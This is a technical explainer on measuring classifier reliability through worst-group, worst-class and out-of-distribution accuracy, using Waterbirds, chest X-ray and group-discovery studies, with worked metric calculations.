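# Worst-category and out-of-distribution accuracy as measures of neural-network reliability

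## What average accuracy leaves out

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird" for a photograph of a bird. Most image and text classifiers are now neural networks, which engineers fit to examples instead of programming rule by rule. The usual score for a classifier is its accuracy, the share of all test inputs that it labels correctly. A network with 95% accuracy may spread its errors evenly over all kinds of input or make nearly all of them on one rare kind. It may also do much worse on images from a hospital or camera that supplied none of the test data. Worst-category accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any category of input, shows when errors are concentrated in one category. Out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on data from a different source or condition with the same set of labels, shows how well the original score predicts performance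 on such data.

### Training, validation and testing

The network takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes one score per label. It scales the scores to add up to one and outputs the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, often millions of them. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss on labelled examples, which are pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label. The loss measures how bad the output is when the correct label is y. The simplest loss is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Its average over a set of examples is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate.

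Zero-one loss is of little use in training because a tiny change to the weights usually doesn't change the loss, so it can't be used to work out which way to move them. Training therefore uses a smooth loss, most often cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the score on the correct label. Cross-entropy is large for confident mistakes and close to zero for confident correct answers. It is about 4.6 when the correct label has a score of 0.01, 0.69 at a score of 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.9.

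What a developer wants to know is the risk, the expected loss over the whole population of inputs that the classifier will meet. Nobody has that population. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) sets out the standard substitute: take n labelled examples and choose the weights that minimise the average loss over them,

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the classifier's output for example i. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a network. Every example has the same weight in the sum, 1/n, so a kind of input that makes up 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight, however much may depend on it in use.

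A large network can fit its training set almost perfectly, so a low average loss on that set proves little by itself. Developers therefore hold back some labelled data. They use a validation set to compare versions of the model, decide when to stop training and choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that training does not adjust. They use a separate test set to get the final score. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) reserves "test" for data that played no role in development, because a score used to guide development choices tends to be too high.

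Using a test score to predict future performance assumes that training examples, test examples and future inputs are all independent draws from the same distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption). Shuffling one collection of data and splitting it makes the training and test sets alike, but it can't show whether future inputs will resemble that collection. Accuracy on such a test set is called in-distribution accuracy. Baygin and colleagues give the case of 600 EEG epochs, short stretches of recorded brain activity, from 30 people. If a random split puts recordings of the same people in both the training and test sets, the score measures performance on people whose data the model was trained on, and a clinic learns little about how the model will perform on new patients. Repeating the random split many times makes the estimate more stable, but it still doesn't measure performance on new patients.

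### The Waterbirds dataset

A standard example of a misleading average is Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds, which includes the species and a pixel-level outline of each bird. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, "waterbirds" and all other species "landbirds". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from a second collection, Places, using oceans and natural lakes as water backgrounds and bamboo and broadleaf forests as land backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

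A group is a subset of the data defined by a label, an attribute or both. In Waterbirds, the label (kind of bird) and the attribute (background) together give four groups. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding groups without annotations, lists their sizes. The last column of the table adds the accuracy of a hypothetical classifier that uses only the background and predicts "waterbird" whenever it is water.

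| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Accuracy from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 100% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 0% |

The background rule labels 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, which is 95.0%. A classifier that always answers "landbird" gets 76.8%. A developer who tested the background rule on a random sample held out from the training images would also measure about 95%, and could not tell from that figure that the rule uses no information about the bird.

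Sagawa and colleagues avoided this by balancing the backgrounds in the validation and test sets, so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The background rule scores exactly 50% on their test set. Balancing also raised the number of waterbirds on land in the test set to 642. With the training set's 95/5 split, there would be about 64, too few to measure accuracy on that group well. Sagawa and colleagues point out that they could balance the groups only because they made the images themselves. They couldn't have generated more examples of a rare group in an ordinary dataset.

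### Spurious correlations

The link between water and waterbirds is a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the label that helps in the training data but fails elsewhere. Real networks use the bird as well as the background, so their results are less extreme than those of the imaginary rule. Still, an ERM network in the original experiments had an average accuracy of 97.3% but only 60.0% on its worst group. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained networks on Waterbirds without the usual pretraining on a larger image collection. ERM reached 88.8% in distribution and 32.2% on the worst group, which is below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two labels.

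The shape of the cross-entropy loss helps explain why networks learn to rely on the background. According to Li and colleagues, a network can use the spurious feature to fit most of the examples correctly and confidently. The loss on those examples then flattens out near zero and barely pushes the weights towards the features that define the label, here the bird itself. The network overfits to the remaining minority examples, 240 of them in Waterbirds, without learning anything that carries over to new images of the same kind. The measurements of Sagawa and colleagues fit this account. Their ERM networks reached at least 99.9% training accuracy even on the worst group, so checking each group's training accuracy would not have revealed the failure, which appears only on held-out images.

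Using the background is arguably not a mistake. Birdwatchers use habitat too, and the background is good evidence on data with the same mix as the training set. The 95% correctly measures how often the rule succeeds on that mix. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes spurious correlations as non-causal relationships between input and label that may shift in deployment. The definition is right to emphasize deployment, because calling a correlation spurious is partly a judgement about where people will use the model, and we can't make that judgement from training-set statistics alone.

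Waterbirds is artificial, and its creators chose the 95% themselves, but models show similar dependence on data that nobody designed to produce it. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) tested models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by removing small pieces of an image one at a time and observing the effect on the output. For certain classes, several models relied strongly on cues outside the object, such as watermarks and background artifacts, in many images. Models that combine images and language have the same weakness. In *SpurLens* (2025), researchers asked Qwen2-VL to describe photographs in detail. It mentioned an absent target object in 8.8% of cases when the photograph contained cues associated with that object, and in 1.4% when it did not.

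### Four ways test data can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Surveys often classify shifts by which part of the probability distribution changes. For example, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates changes in the inputs, the label frequencies, and the relation between inputs and labels. For choosing a test, it is more practical to classify shifts by what happened to the data, because each of the four resulting types requires a different measurement.

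In subpopulation shift, the proportions of the groups change while the images within each group stay the same. The measure for it is worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the accuracies computed separately on each group. Overall accuracy on any mix of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. This makes worst-group accuracy useful to someone who does not know the mix in advance. Sagawa and colleagues also train against the worst mix, a method known as distributionally robust optimisation. Worst-group accuracy is no longer a guaranteed minimum if the images within a group change too, for example if the group of waterbirds on land now shows gulls in a car park instead of gulls in a bamboo forest.

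The inputs may also be corrupted. Noise or blur in a photograph of a bird, for example, does not change the correct label. This is a case of covariate shift, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of the inputs that leaves the distribution of the label given the input unchanged. Testers can produce such data by applying artificial corruptions of graded severity to a clean test set, and they report accuracy on the corrupted copies.

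In Camelyon17, a collection of microscope slides of tissue, the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth. Hospitals differ in how they stain slides and collect samples, and a network can learn artifacts of these processes that aren't informative at other hospitals. The appropriate measure is out-of-distribution accuracy on the new hospital's slides, compared with in-distribution accuracy on slides from the original three. For ERM, Li and colleagues measured 78.3% and 95.2% respectively. Per-group scores on the original hospitals can't replace this measure, because the fourth hospital's slides are not a mixture of theirs.

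Finally, an input may belong to no known class, as when someone gives the bird classifier a photograph of a lorry. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls the appearance of unknown classes semantic shift. Accuracy is meaningless for these inputs, since neither "waterbird" nor "landbird" is right, but researchers can measure how well a detector flags them. Lust and Condurache (2020), in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a detector as a second function that computes a number for each input and raises an alarm when the number reaches a threshold. A common score for detectors is the probability that a random unknown input gets a higher number than a random familiar one. Much of the literature on detection uses "out-of-distribution" for exactly these inputs, so a good result for "out-of-distribution detection" does not imply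 good out-of-distribution accuracy, or vice versa.

Real shifts often combine these differences. In FMoW, a collection of satellite images that Li and colleagues also used, the test images come from a later period than the training images and accuracy varies across regions of the world, so they report the worst region's accuracy on the later images. Some cases are borderline, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog given to a classifier whose label is "dog". The breed is new, but accuracy can still be measured because the label is known.

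*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares new subtypes with image corruptions that reduce the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a common image network, by the same amount. The network's confidence, the score on its chosen label, fell by an average of 17.3 points under corruption and 9.9 points on the new subtypes. An operator who watched for falling confidence would therefore be more likely to notice corruption, such as from a dirty lens, than a new subtype, such as an unfamiliar breed.

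### The meaning of reliability

Engineers use "reliability" broadly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning a limit on how much harm a failure does. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on external environments or retain memory.

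Worst-category and out-of-distribution accuracy measure a narrower property, accuracy that holds across categories and conditions. The closest property in the list above is robustness. Rabanser and colleagues score robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, so a system that is equally poor everywhere gets a perfect score. The same system would score badly on worst-category and out-of-distribution accuracy because both are absolute figures.

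A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A calibrated model can still have low accuracy. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input and divides its confidence evenly among equally common labels. Reliability in the narrow sense concerns variation that arises without an adversary, so it is distinct from resistance to deliberate attack, which concerns inputs that an adversary constructs to cause an error. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that robustness to attack does not translate into robustness to distribution shift.

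## Deciding which groups to test

Worst-group accuracy depends on the list of groups, so the tester first has to choose that list. For example, on images with the training set's proportions, the imaginary classifier that looks only at the background of a Waterbirds photograph has very different worst-group accuracies under three reasonable lists.

| Groups | Accuracy of the background rule | Lowest |
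|---|---|---|
| Label classes | Landbirds 95.0%, waterbirds 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Attribute values | Land backgrounds 98.4%, water backgrounds 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Label-by-attribute cells | Matching backgrounds 100%, mismatched backgrounds 0% | 0% |

Splitting a group can lower the worst-group accuracy but never raise it, because the group's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of its parts. Using smaller groups can therefore reveal low accuracy that a larger group's average hides, but it requires more annotation and leaves fewer test images in each.

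### Classes, attributes and cells

Using label classes as the groups requires no extra annotation, since the test set already has labels. Per-class accuracy is enough to catch a classifier that does badly on a rare class, such as one that labels every bird "landbird" and so gets every waterbird wrong. It can't show a failure in one part of a class when the classifier does well on the rest.

Measuring accuracy by group requires recording the attribute that defines the groups for every test image. If patients' sex is recorded, researchers can check whether an X-ray classifier works as well for women as for men, but a gap between them may have a cause other than sex. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that did better for one sex. Resampling the data by sex did not close the gap. Researchers later found that men's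 and women's images differed in how often they showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as signs of disease. When they balanced the test data for these objects, the model did equally well for both sexes.

Alloula and colleagues recreated the problem by training classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. In the training data, the presence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases for one sex and 80% for the other. A classifier that relied only on pacemakers would therefore show a 15-point gap between the sexes without using sex at all. On validation data with the same correlations, their ERM network had a gap of 11.6 points between the sexes and only 5.8 points between patients with and without a pacemaker, so a tester with only that data would have concluded that sex was the problem. On test data without the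 correlations, the gap between the sexes was 5.2 points and the pacemaker gap was 22.0.

Choosing the wrong groups also makes retraining less effective. Alloula and colleagues tested methods that rebalance the training data by group on four datasets. When they defined groups by the attribute that showed the visible gap, the worst accuracy across that attribute's values averaged 69.4%, slightly below the 70.5% from standard training (ERM). Defining groups by combinations of the label and the attribute behind the spurious correlation instead raised that average to 77.9%.

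Research on spurious correlations usually measures accuracy separately for each combination of label and attribute, called a cell, which requires annotations for both. In medical diagnosis, each patient group has two cells. Accuracy on people who have the disease is called sensitivity, and accuracy on people who don't is called specificity. Testing by cell still misses any failure tied to an attribute that nobody recorded.

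### Four types of subpopulation shift

The skew in the training data gives some guidance on which labels and attributes to include. Yang and colleagues describe an input x by its core features, which define the label (the bird), and its attributes a (the background). Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label y into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y).

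The first factor is the evidence from the bird itself, which they assume stays the same between training and use. The second is the additional evidence from the background, and the third is how common the label is. Each of their four types of subpopulation shift is a way the training data can distort the second or third factor.

| Type of shift | Training data | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute is much more common with one label than overall | Normalised mutual information, 2I(A;Y) / (H(A) + H(Y)) |
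| Attribute imbalance | One attribute value is much more common than another | Normalised entropy, H(A) / log(number of values) |
| Class imbalance | One label is much more common than another | Normalised entropy, H(Y) / log(number of labels) |
| Unseen attributes | A group in the test set has no training examples | Indicator: yes or no |

Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, is zero when every example has the same value and highest when all values are equally common, so a normalised entropy of 1 means perfect balance. Mutual information, I(A;Y) = H(A) + H(Y) − H(A,Y), measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. In the Waterbirds training set, with base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 0.7817 for the label, 0.8249 for the background and 1.0683 for the two jointly. The mutual information is therefore 0.5383, and the normalised mutual information is 2 × 0.5383 / 1.6066 = 0.67.

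These figures describe a dataset and do not predict how badly a model will do on it. CXRMultisite combines X-rays from two sources so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. Its normalised mutual information is only 0.13, because pneumonia is so rare there that the label has little entropy, and mutual information cannot exceed the label's entropy. Yet ERM's worst-group accuracy was 50.1% on CXRMultisite and 69.1% on Waterbirds. On CheXpert, with groups defined by race, gender and diagnosis, the mutual information was close to zero and worst-group accuracy was 41.7%. Yang and colleagues point out that the measure does not account for whether a network can detect the attribute from the input.

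The type of shift affects what a developer can do next. The training methods in Yang and colleagues' benchmark gave consistent gains over ERM for spurious correlations and class imbalance, little gain for attribute imbalance and none for unseen attributes. A tester who suspects unseen attributes has to collect test images for groups that the training set lacks. For NICO++, which has 60 classes and six contexts such as grass and water, Yang and colleagues reserved every class-context pair with fewer than 75 images for validation and testing.

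### Intersections of several attributes

A model may do much worse for women of colour than for women overall or people of colour overall, so testing one attribute at a time can miss the failure. Crossing the attributes solves this, but the number of groups grows quickly. Five attributes with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 groups, and a two-valued label doubles that. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) reach 2,592 groups by crossing three two-valued attributes, one three-valued attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, without including age.

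The lowest cell accuracy is unreliable when cells are small. Suppose a test set has exactly ten images in each of the 1,024 cells, and a model's true accuracy is 90% in all of them. A given cell has about a 0.16% chance of scoring 50% or lower, but the chance that at least one cell does is about 81%. Real cells vary in size, and many would hold one image or none.

Kearns and colleagues propose multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the data and requiring the product to stay below a tolerance. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups. A group with 15% accuracy when overall accuracy is 85% has a gap of 0.70. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the product is 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007, which passes at a tolerance of 0.01. If the developer collects more data until the group makes up 20%, the same gap gives 0.14 and fails, so the rule gives developers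 an incentive to collect less data about the group.

*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids testing every combination of attributes. Its system for medical images, CAPRA, takes the worst case over one attribute at a time and skips values that too few images have. To handle missing records, it uses separate models to predict attributes such as age band or image quality from the image, and calibrates the predicted probabilities on a small set of images with true records. The resulting groups are large and have plain names, but CAPRA can miss a failure confined to a combination, such as older women with blurred images. Any minimum group size can also hide failures in the groups it excludes, so a tester who sets one should report those groups as untested.

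### Hidden stratification

Sometimes nobody has labelled the group a model fails on. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied classes that contain unlabelled subclasses, which they call hidden stratification. A model can fail on one of these subclasses while still scoring well on the class as a whole.

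Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A network trained on CXR14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays, had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. A radiologist then marked which of the positive test images showed a chest drain, the common treatment. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Untreated cases are the life-threatening ones, but 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated.

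Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such subclasses. In schema completion, experts list the subclasses more fully in advance and label the test data accordingly. A hip-fracture model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% turned out to have a sensitivity of 90.0% on subtle fractures and 91.1% on cervical ones. Schema completion takes a lot of expert time and misses any subclass the experts did not think of. In error auditing, a person looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains. The auditor only has to label subclasses that look suspicious, but may overlook a rare one.

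The third way is to let an algorithm propose the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means, which sorts points around k centres, to the features that their networks computed for each image. On CXR14, drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error one, so an analyst could have spotted the pattern by comparing the two. On a set of bone X-rays, the clustering failed to separate the known subclasses. Implanted hardware appeared in 29% of the images in one cluster and 26% of those in the other.

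### Recovering subclasses with GEORGE

GEORGE, a method from Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, turns this idea into a full procedure:

1. Train an ordinary ERM network on the class labels.
2. Run every image through it and keep the output of the second-to-last layer, a list of numbers from which the last layer computes the scores. Compress these lists to fewer dimensions.
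3. Cluster the images of each class separately. The program chooses the number of clusters by how well they separate, splits them further to catch small ones and discards splits that look spurious.
4. Compute accuracy in every cluster. The lowest figure estimates the accuracy on the worst subclass.
5. Train a new network with group DRO, which minimises the highest average loss over the clusters.

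The argument for looking for groups in the network's own features is that its answer depends only on those features. If two subclasses of a class had identical distributions in feature space, the network would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the features separate the subclasses to some degree, and a larger gap implies more separation. A clustering program may still fail to divide the subclasses correctly.

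In the experiments, worst-cluster accuracy was well below overall accuracy but still overestimated the true worst-subclass accuracy. On Waterbirds, the ERM network had an overall accuracy of 97.3%, a worst-cluster accuracy of 76.8% and a true worst-subclass accuracy of 63.3%. On CelebA, where the task is to tell blond from non-blond hair in celebrity photographs, the figures were 95.7%, 59.1% and 41.1%. Mixed clusters help explain the overestimate. In every run on Waterbirds, one cluster contained at least 95% of the waterbirds on land, but these could make up as little as 15% of the cluster. The rest were mostly easy images, which raised its accuracy. The estimate also depends on how the tester weights the data. Without the reweighting that Sohoni and colleagues applied to the Waterbirds test set, worst-cluster accuracy was within two percentage points of the true worst-subclass accuracy.

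Retraining on the clusters raised worst-subclass accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.3% to 76.2%, compared with 90.7% when group DRO had the true subclass labels. Clustering can also find subclasses that are missing from the annotations. In 60% of runs on a skin-lesion dataset, GEORGE split the benign images without a coloured patch into two clusters. Diagnosis had required a biopsy for 77% of the images in one cluster and under 7% in the other.

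The choice of features limits what the method can find. Sohoni and colleagues replaced GEORGE's features with those of a large pretrained network, which raised its CelebA result to 86.0% but worsened its Waterbirds result. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to ignore nuisance variables, so their features may contain little trace of a subtle change in how a scanner took the image. Such a change could still cause errors by blurring the evidence of disease, and the affected images could be scattered among other hard cases.

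### Two group-discovery studies from 2026

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, use the network's mistakes in place of clusters. Their network first learns the classes. Images that it gets right go to an "easy" branch for their class and the rest to a "hard" branch. The network then trains again with the branches as labels, and the process can repeat. The reasoning is that a network learns the spurious feature first, so its early errors fall mostly on images where that feature misleads. If the feature matches the label in a share ρ of images, and the early network departs from it in a share ε, the proportion of errors that come from minority groups is

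(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the fraction is 0.049 / 0.068, or 72%, although the minority groups make up only 5% of the data.

On Waterbirds, the hard branches captured 82.2% of the landbirds on water and 74.4% of the waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0%, against 76.2% for GEORGE, but GEORGE did better on two datasets of handwritten digits. A branch that captures most of a minority group can still contain mostly common images. The easy landbird branch kept 92.3% of the landbirds on land. If the other 7.7% went to the hard landbird branch, that branch would hold about 269 landbirds on land and 151 landbirds on water at the training set's proportions. Garg and colleagues state that the method fails when the minority's features are easy to learn, because the minority's images never show up as errors.

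In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested group discovery on 223,228 chest X-rays from an unusually well-annotated collection. They trained a classifier to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, then clustered images using the classifier's predictions and features from CLIP, a general-purpose image-and-text model. This produced 15 groups, each with between 223 and 4,354 test images.

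| | Groups from recorded attributes | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80–0.94 | 0.61–0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39–0.60 | 0.10–0.98 |
| AUC | 0.82–0.88 | 0.67–0.89 |

The wider ranges overstate the advantage of discovering groups by clustering, because the clustering used the classifier's predictions. The group with the lowest accuracy consists almost entirely of images that the classifier marked as positive, which is why its sensitivity is 0.98 and its specificity is 0.02. Its accuracy of 0.61 is roughly the share of those images that show cardiomegaly. A clinic could use that figure to judge how far to trust a positive result, but the group doesn't identify a kind of patient.

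One of the more informative groups consisted disproportionately of men with a high body mass index. Accuracy there was 0.89, slightly above the overall 0.87, but sensitivity was 0.10, so the classifier missed about nine in ten of the group's cardiomegaly cases. The tester has to split discovered groups by label too, or many easy negatives will hide a failure like this one. The groups also changed with the features. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical data, four of the 15 groups were associated with lung diseases, whereas none had been before.

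### Checking that a discovered group is real

Any of these methods will find a bad group by chance if it searches enough candidates, as in the 1,024 cells above. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) gives examples from SliceLine, a program that searches for combinations of properties with high error rates. In one test of language models, a combination of two properties had an error rate of 88%, and adding a third property raised it to 95%. The paper treats such results as candidate groups that still need confirmation.

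The usual remedy is to search for groups on one part of the data and measure accuracy on another. If bad luck alone produced a cell's 50%, accuracy on fresh images from that cell will be around 90% on average. Bissoto and colleagues fitted their clusters on the validation set, then assigned test images to them and measured accuracy on those images. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that accuracy in 11 of the 15 groups differed significantly from accuracy on all other images. They also added two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, to a copy of the data, and the search recovered all four combinations of the marks being present or absent. They made the marks strong on purpose, so this shows only that the method can find obvious groups.

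If a group is defined by both the label and the model's prediction, it can select for errors even in new data. For example, the group "images of waterbirds that the model classifies as landbirds" will have an accuracy of zero on any dataset. Domino uses both labels and predictions to form groups. Bissoto and colleagues removed the labels so that the method would work on unlabelled images, which also stops the clustering from selecting errors directly.

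A tester can also misdescribe a group whose low accuracy recurs on fresh data. According to *Domino* (2022), a discovered group should have low accuracy and be coherent, meaning that its members share something recognisable. Researchers usually score discovery methods on data where they already know the failing groups. A common score, which *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses, takes the ten images most likely to belong to a discovered group and counts how many belong to the matching true group. Scoring against known groups can't show how well a method finds failures that nobody knew about.

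In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 participants 40 groups of photographs and asked them to describe in words where an object detector failed. The researchers then gathered new photographs that fitted each description and measured the detector's accuracy on them. Participants were right more often when they saw groups from discovery algorithms than when they saw a random set of errors. However, the number of photographs in a group that fitted the description did not predict whether the description was right, and different people often described the same group differently. A coherent-looking group is therefore weak evidence of where a model fails until someone tests its description on new images. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds a stricter check, keeping a description only if errors become steadily more likely as images fit it better.

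Some groups remain unexplained even after confirmation. Two of the groups that Bissoto and colleagues found had similar recorded attributes but differed by 24 points in sensitivity. The researchers suggest that a clinic can still send images from an unexplained, error-prone group to a specialist and keep the group as a hard test set for later versions of the model.

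## Computing worst-group accuracy and the scores beside it

After choosing the groups, a tester counts the test images in each group g (n_g) and how many of them the classifier labels correctly (c_g). The group's accuracy is a_g = c_g / n_g. The usual scores reduce the list of group accuracies to one number in different ways, and they can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

### Definitions

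Worst-group accuracy is the minimum of the list, min_g a_g. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it for the whole population as the lowest probability, across groups, that the classifier is right on a random member of the group. The figure from a test set estimates this population value. Worst-class accuracy is the same minimum when the groups are the label classes alone.

An average also needs a weight w_g for each group, with the weights adding up to one:

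average = Σ_g w_g a_g.

Weighting each group's accuracy by the group's share of the test set gives the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly. Weighting by the group's share of the training set instead estimates accuracy on new data with the training mix of groups. Equal weights give adjusted accuracy. Balanced accuracy applies equal weights to classes instead of groups. It is the mean of the per-class recalls, where a class's recall is the share of its members that the classifier labels correctly.

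The formula for the average assumes that every example belongs to exactly one group, which isn't always true. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labeled "toxic" or "non-toxic". *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of crossing the two labels with eight identities that a comment may mention, such as "female" or "Muslim", which gives 16 groups. A comment about Muslim women belongs to two groups, and a comment that mentions none of the eight identities belongs to none. The minimum is still well defined, but overall accuracy is no longer a weighted average of the group accuracies and could in principle be lower than all of them.

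### A worked example

The table below gives accuracies for an invented Waterbirds classifier. The "correct" columns show each accuracy multiplied by the number of images, so they contain fractions. The training columns use the test accuracies with the training set's mix of groups, rather than accuracies measured on the training images.

| Group | Accuracy | Training images | Correct at that rate | Test images | Correct |
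|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99% | 3,498 | 3,463.0 | 2,255 | 2,232.5 |
| Landbirds on water | 80% | 184 | 147.2 | 2,255 | 1,804.0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 60% | 56 | 33.6 | 642 | 385.2 |
| Waterbirds on water | 95% | 1,057 | 1,004.2 | 642 | 609.9 |
| Total | | 4,795 | 4,648.0 | 5,794 | 5,031.6 |

The scores follow directly:

- Average with training proportions: 4,648.0 / 4,795 = 96.9%
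- Average on the raw test set: 5,031.6 / 5,794 = 86.8%
- Adjusted accuracy: (99 + 80 + 60 + 95) / 4 = 83.5%
- Worst-class accuracy: the lower of (99 + 80) / 2 = 89.5% for landbirds and (60 + 95) / 2 = 77.5% for waterbirds, so 77.5%
- Worst-group accuracy: 60%

Balanced accuracy is (89.5 + 77.5) / 2 = 83.5%, the same as adjusted accuracy. The two agree here only because each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in the test set. CelebA's test set is not balanced this way, and on it Yang and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 93.4% and an adjusted accuracy of 86.9% for the same ERM networks. Blond men are so rare that errors on them barely lower the recall of the blond class.

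Researchers often also report the gap between average and worst accuracy. In the example, it is 36.9 points with training proportions and 26.8 points on the raw test set, so a gap means little unless the tester states the weights. A small gap also doesn't imply high accuracy. A classifier with 50% accuracy in every group has a gap of zero, and a developer can shrink the gap by making the large groups worse. Gaps are more useful for locating a cause. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) includes tests on UrbanCars, a set of car images in which both the background and a second object are spurious cues. It reports a separate gap for each cue and another for both together. Each gap is the accuracy on images where the cue or cues are misleading, minus in-distribution accuracy.

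### Two meanings of "average accuracy"

Papers on Waterbirds use both kinds of average, often without comment. Sagawa and colleagues weight the test-group accuracies by training proportions, because they had artificially balanced the backgrounds in the test set and wanted an in-distribution figure. *Peel, Don't Whack* uses the same weights. Yang and colleagues compute accuracy over all test samples and report an average of 84.1% for ERM, whereas Sagawa and colleagues report 97.3%. The networks also differ, but in the worked example the choice of weights alone changes the average by ten points.

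Mixing the two kinds of average can reverse a conclusion. PDE is a training method that adds the data in stages so that the network learns the features of the bird first. Jo and colleagues list its average accuracy on Waterbirds as 92.4%, next to 97.3% for ERM, which suggests that robustness to the worst group lowers average accuracy by about five points. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, list the same 92.4% for PDE but take ERM's 84.1% from Yang and colleagues, so PDE appears to raise average accuracy by eight points. Averages from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same weights.

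### Softer summaries

Worst-class accuracy becomes awkward when there are hundreds of classes. In long-tailed recognition, a few classes have very many training images and most have only a handful. The worst of these classes may have a recall near zero for every model, and then the minimum can't distinguish between models. Researchers therefore also use means that give more influence to low recalls. For K classes with recalls r₁, …, r_K, these are

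geometric mean = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_K)^(1/K)

harmonic mean = K / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_K).

The minimum, harmonic mean, geometric mean and ordinary mean always run from lowest to highest in that order, though ties are possible. Suppose 99 classes have a recall of 80% and one has a recall of 1%. The ordinary mean is 79.2%, the geometric mean 76.6%, the harmonic mean 44.7% and the minimum 1%. If the last class has a recall of exactly zero, the geometric and harmonic means are zero too. A tester can avoid this by replacing the zero with a small positive number, but the harmonic mean is very sensitive to the choice. It is 44.7% if the replacement is 1% and 8.9% if it is 0.1%.

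The same formulas apply to groups. The next table shows how much each score rises in the worked example when accuracy improves by one point on a single group.

| Score | Value | Gain from landbirds on land | Gain from waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, training proportions | 96.9% | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Average, raw test set | 86.8% | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Adjusted accuracy | 83.5% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
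| Geometric mean of groups | 82.0% | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Harmonic mean of groups | 80.3% | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60.0% | 0 | 1.00 |

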